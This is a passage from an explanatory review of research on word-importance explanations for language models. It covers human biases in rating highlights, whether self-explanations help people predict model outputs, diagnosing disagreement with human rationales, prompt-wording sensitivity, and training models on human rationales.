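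The effect of word length is well supported. It appeared again in a German study about fact-checking and in an English study that used real scores from Integrated Gradients. The effect of emotional meaning didn't reappear with the real scores, so it needs more evidence. The effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues showed importance as bars instead of coloured backgrounds.

A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings from 100 people for words in Wikipedia sentences. When the words were coloured at random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as a unit. Strongly coloured neighbours that were unrelated to a word tended to make it seem less important. The pattern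 was different when the colours showed SHAP scores, so the study is better evidence that neighbours affect ratings than of how they affect them.

These biases complicate any study in which people judge highlights. If readers discount a comma highlighted in red and give extra weight to a highlighted "superb", they will overestimate how closely the model's scores match their own judgements.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

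Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. An explanation should fail this test if it is plausible but false, or if it is faithful but nobody can understand it.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave this task to 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Over 700 questions, that gain is only 14 more correct predictions and could easily be chance.

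Some explanations made participants worse at predicting GPT-4's answers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

Results are more encouraging when language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivered:

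gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Gain is the share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

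Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its behaviour that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's behaviour mainly because it gives sensible reasons and the model usually behaves sensibly.

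People might not benefit as much as these predictors. In Hong and Roth's study with 28 participants, language models doing the same kind of task gained about 15 to 32 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

Most of this evidence concerns explanations in full sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested important words directly, using MExGen to score the parts of encyclopaedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted how three open-source models would answer another question about the same passage. Telling it the most important word changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. The most important sentence raised accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and the model's step-by-step reasoning by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

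The test was hard for word scores because the researchers chose the second question at random. The most important word for a question about when a city was founded may be irrelevant to a question about who ruled it. A fairer test would keep the question the same, change either the highlighted word or another word in the passage, and ask people which change would alter the model's answer.

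## What low agreement can reveal

When a model's highest-scoring words differ from the words people marked, the agreement score can't show why. The model may be using the wrong evidence, or it may have found another sound way to do the task. The importance scores may also be inaccurate, or people may have left out words that matter.

### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose a person marks "superb" as evidence that the review "The plot drags, but Adams is superb" is positive, while an attribution method gives "Adams" the highest score. To test the model's reliance on the name, a researcher could replace only "Adams" with an unfamiliar name and run both versions. The review is still positive, so if the model's confidence score for "positive" drops sharply, the model was relying on the name.

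Now suppose "but" gets the highest score, and replacing it with "and" also lowers the model's confidence. The model relies on "but", which may be sensible because critics often put their verdict after that word. Testing the model on new reviews can distinguish this from relying on the actor's name. A model that relies on the name will misclassify bad reviews of films with Adams in them, while one that uses "but" to find the verdict should correctly call "Adams is superb, but the plot drags" negative.

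If replacing "Adams" doesn't change the model's output, the score was probably wrong, unless "Adams" and "superb" are each enough to produce that output. Replacing "superb" alone and then both words together tests for this. Scoring the review again also helps if the second method works differently from the first, since two gradient methods may make the same mistake.

Checking an annotator's selection requires testing other readers. If a review says "superb and brilliant" and the annotator marked only "superb", new readers could judge the review with "superb" blacked out. If they still call it positive, the unmarked words also contain evidence, and the readers can say whether "brilliant" is part of it.

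| Cause of low agreement | Effect of changing only the disputed word | Test that would confirm the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on an irrelevant word | The output changes | The model fails on new texts where the word points to the wrong answer |
| The model uses another sound route | The output changes | The model stays accurate on such texts |
| The score is inaccurate | The output stays the same, with or without the marked words | A different kind of method gives the word a low score |
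| The human selection is incomplete | The output changes | New readers can do the task without the marked words, and they accept the disputed word as evidence |

Low average agreement can have all four causes at once, since the average covers many words and texts. Researchers therefore have to apply the tests to each disputed word individually.

### Overlooked words in wrong programs

Kou and colleagues worked out what was wrong with each of 211 incorrect programs, 172 written by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4. Two of the researchers then judged whether the importance scores from BERT replacement explained each mistake.

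| Pattern | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Low scores for a condition | 6 |
| Low scores for a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
| Low scores for an operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| Low scores for a data type | 7 |
| High score for the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |
| No pattern found | 154 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that these patterns explain 57 of the errors, or 27%. In 25 of the 57, the right word had a high score but the model misinterpreted it. Only the remaining 32, 15% of the sample, are consistent with the model overlooking something. The unexplained errors included syntax mistakes, undefined variables and infinite loops.

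In one of the 32 cases, CodeGen had to write a function that recognises an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. Its program checks whether the text contains "ab", so it correctly accepts "ab" and "abbb" but wrongly rejects "a", which has zero "b"s. None of the highest-scoring words were in the phrase "followed by zero or more", so Kou and colleagues infer that the model ignored the condition.

The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. If BERT filled the blank for "zero" with "zero" again, the word would get a low score however much CodeGen relied on it. A better test would change "zero or more" to "one or more", which CodeGen's program already handles correctly. If CodeGen writes the same program for both descriptions, "zero" had no effect. If the programs differ, "zero" had an effect that the score didn't capture.

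The analysis covered only wrong programs, so we don't know how often the same patterns occur in correct ones. CodeGen's top 10 words left out 31% of the words programmers had marked, or about two per description, so anyone looking for an overlooked word will often find one, even when the program works. A fairer test would show judges the descriptions and scores without the programs and ask them to predict which programs had failed.

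The 25 misinterpreted words are a different problem. One task is to compute the nth Bell number, the number of ways to divide n items into groups. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 15, but CodeGen wrote a function for factorials, which begin 1, 2, 6, 24. "Bell" was among the highest-scoring words, so the scores agreed with any programmer who marked it as important. CodeGen had apparently not learned what a Bell number is. Adding the definition to the prompt would test this, but making the model attend more to "Bell" would probably not help.

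The patterns explained 54 of CodeGen's 172 errors (31%) but only 3 of GPT-4's 39 (8%). With so few GPT-4 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, still below CodeGen's. Yet GPT-4 had the lower agreement with programmers under the same scoring method, so low agreement was evidently a poor guide to how often a model's errors came from overlooked words. The two possible reasons for GPT-4's low agreement, an unfamiliar reasoning strategy and inaccurate scores, could also explain this result.

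### Strengthening the effect of chosen words

If a model fails because it overlooks a phrase, strengthening the effect of that phrase should help. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, do this by running the model twice at each step, once with the full prompt and once with the chosen words masked. They combine the two sets of logits, the raw values from which a model calculates the probability of each next token:

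adjusted logits = ω · (logits with full prompt) + (1 − ω) · (logits with chosen words masked)

When ω is 1, nothing changes. When it is 1.5, the formula adds half of the difference the chosen words make. For "count the uppercase vowels", a user might choose "uppercase vowels", so that the model keeps following those words as the program gets longer.

The method improved results for six models on nearly every benchmark and never lowered them. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained the most, rising from 75.6% to 88.5% of HumanEval tasks solved. Gains on two harder benchmarks averaged less than two percentage points.

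These results support the idea that models underuse parts of the prompt, but less strongly than they appear to. Where tests were available, Tian and Zhang applied the method only after the model's first program had failed. The method therefore couldn't break a correct program, and almost any change that led to a different second attempt might have solved a few more tasks. Strengthening randomly chosen words on the same failed tasks would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right words.

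### When a small change of wording changes the answer

*Think or Step-by-Step?* describes a case in which GPT-4o mini gave different answers to a maths problem after the instructions "ignore irrelevant information" and "ignore unrelated information", which most people would take to mean the same thing. In the problem, Niles collects money from six book-club members, who each pay $150 for snacks, $30 for each of six hardbacks and $12 for each of six paperbacks. The model gave the correct total, $2,412, when the instruction used "irrelevant". It charged each member for only one book of each kind when the instruction used "unrelated", and answered $1,152.

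The paper's explanation is that the model overlooked numbers written as words. But the model did use the "six" in "six members", so the spelling can't be the whole reason.

In another case, removing a word that people would expect to help led to the correct answer. The question says a banana costs 3 rupees and an apple costs 4, and asks for the cost of "4 dozen apples and bananas". With the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", GPT-4o mini assumed 24 of each fruit and answered 168. Without "step-by-step", it assumed 48 of each and answered 336, which is the answer in the dataset. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the model interpreted the ambiguous question differently after the edit.

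Some changed answers don't involve a change in reasoning. In a puzzle about people swapping balls, the model concluded that Bob had the yellow ball whether or not the instruction included the word "right". But without "right", it chose option B, the white ball, instead of option A, the yellow one. ZIP counts this as complete disagreement.

The ZIP score for translation depends on how closely each version matches a reference translation. With "refine the translation" in the prompt, GPT-4o mini translated a German sentence as "The father of our nation knew something about bad press." When "enhance" replaced "refine", it wrote that the founding father "was aware of the negative publicity". The paper says this change degraded the translation. The new version is looser and adds "founding", but much of the drop in its score comes from different words with nearly the same meaning.

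These cases show that GPT-4o mini can produce both answers. They don't show that the edit caused the difference, because the researchers ran the model with some randomness. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time with either wording, running each version once will give a right answer to the original and a wrong answer to the edited version 16% of the time. With 150 problems per dataset and about nine altered prompts per word, the researchers had well over a thousand pairs to choose from for each word.

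A few chosen cases cannot show how common an effect is. On the dataset with the book-club problem, "irrelevant" had a ZIP score of 6.51, so more than nine in ten comparisons gave the same answer. Running both versions of one problem 50 times each would show whether the edit matters for that problem. If removing "step-by-step" reliably led to the right answer on that problem, that would disprove the claim that the phrase always helps, but estimating the phrase's usual effect would still require many problems.

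### Whether training on human rationales helps

If models often fail because they rely on the wrong words, training them to rely on the words people mark should improve them. A common approach adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = L(classification) + λ · L(rationale)

L(classification) penalises wrong labels, and L(rationale) penalises importance scores that differ from the human rationale. The number λ sets how much the rationale counts.

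In an early experiment on film reviews, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two small neural networks that gave some sentences more weight than others. One learned the weights from human rationales and the other learned them without any. The network trained on rationales classified 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly, against 88.5% for the other. This result is encouraging, but the difference is only three reviews, and the researchers had picked the best of several training runs.

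The improvement in explanations was clearer. Crowdworkers compared the three sentences each network weighted most in 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and rated them equal for 36%. But when both networks were wrong, the rationale-trained one tended to highlight sentences that supported the mistake, while the other highlighted more evidence for the correct label. Strout and colleagues had too few such cases to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, the other network's explanations might be more useful for finding mistakes, even though they are less convincing.

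#### Accuracy

More recent experiments have not found a reliable gain in accuracy. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on 14 tasks, with a penalty on attention in the last layer. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, about what we would expect if the rationales made no difference.

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers to favour the correct label more strongly when given only the words people had marked as rationales than when given random words from the same text. The training penalty didn't use importance scores. Agreement between LIME scores and human rationales rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.4 to 7.0 points. Accuracy rose slightly in five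 and fell in four. The largest gain in agreement came with the largest loss of accuracy, 9.4 points, in a simple model based on word counts. These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose how much weight to give the rationales after seeing the test results.

Training on programmers' eye movements has given more positive results. *EyeMulator* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 27 programmers to estimate which kinds of token people look at most, then gave those tokens more weight in training. The reported scores improved in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of training data. Llama-3.2-1B's exact matches when translating Java into C# rose from 56.9% to 60.5%. But the researchers selected some of the training settings and runs they reported, and their weights also favoured rare tokens. Assigning the gaze weights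 to random kinds of token would show how much of the improvement comes from where programmers looked. The study also concerns words within code, so it doesn't show that training on marked prompt words would help.

#### Robustness

Training on rationales might help a model more on unfamiliar texts, because a shortcut that works on the training data may fail elsewhere. In the experiments by Kamp and colleagues, BERT's F1 at recognising arguments rose by 14% on new topics but only 1% on familiar ones. None of the other three models improved on the new topics.

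In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) examined whether such gains come from relying more on the marked words. They trained a model on short film reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. One version had a penalty on attention in the top layer only, while a stricter version had to keep its attention across all layers close to the rationales. They then rescored the words with methods not used in training.

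| Measure | No rationales | Top-layer attention | All layers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Agreement, attention across layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Agreement, Input×Gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Agreement, DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, short film reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, long film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| F1, Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
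| F1, Amazon reviews | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Agreement here is the ROC-AUC in per cent (chance is 50). DecompX traces each token's contribution through the whole model.

With the penalty on top-layer attention, agreement more than doubled when measured by that attention but hardly changed by the other three measures in the table. The model had apparently learned to produce attention weights that better matched the human judgements while its lower layers worked much as before. It also did slightly better on unfamiliar reviews, partly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the marked words probably doesn't explain this improvement, since the other measures showed little change in which words the model used.

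The strict version relied more on the marked words by every measure, but its F1 was lower on all four kinds of review. Forcing a model to use the words in a rationale can evidently keep it from using other useful evidence. Ferreira and colleagues studied only one model and one task, and an algorithm derived the training rationales from people's sentiment ratings for phrases. Rationales that people had marked directly might work better.

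#### Explanations

The same problem affects claims that rationale training improves explanations. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT's attention to match the words that annotators had marked in online posts. Counting a match when the model's selection and the annotators' overlapped by more than half, F1 was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier model. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for BERT without rationale training.

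For the main results, the researchers trained one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT and took the importance scores from that same head. A model can change one head to match people without changing much else. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Removing the highlighted words lowered the trained model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT, but the highlighted words alone came closer to being enough for the trained model's prediction. Scoring the posts again by gradients or perturbation would show whether the rest of the model had changed too.

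Closer agreement with annotators may not mean that a model has picked out the words that matter most. In the post "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back", while the trained model attended most to "hate" and "all". Eilertsen and colleagues present this as an improvement because annotators had marked those words. But the hostile part of the post is arguably "Go back to where you came from", and "hate" appears in a denial.

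A rationale may be a poor target for training because it leaves out evidence. Kamp and colleagues tested this with posts that several people had annotated. Training on every word any annotator had marked mostly worked better than training only on the words they had all marked. The disputed words seem to have contained useful evidence, so a model that disagrees with one annotator about them may be using words that another would have chosen.
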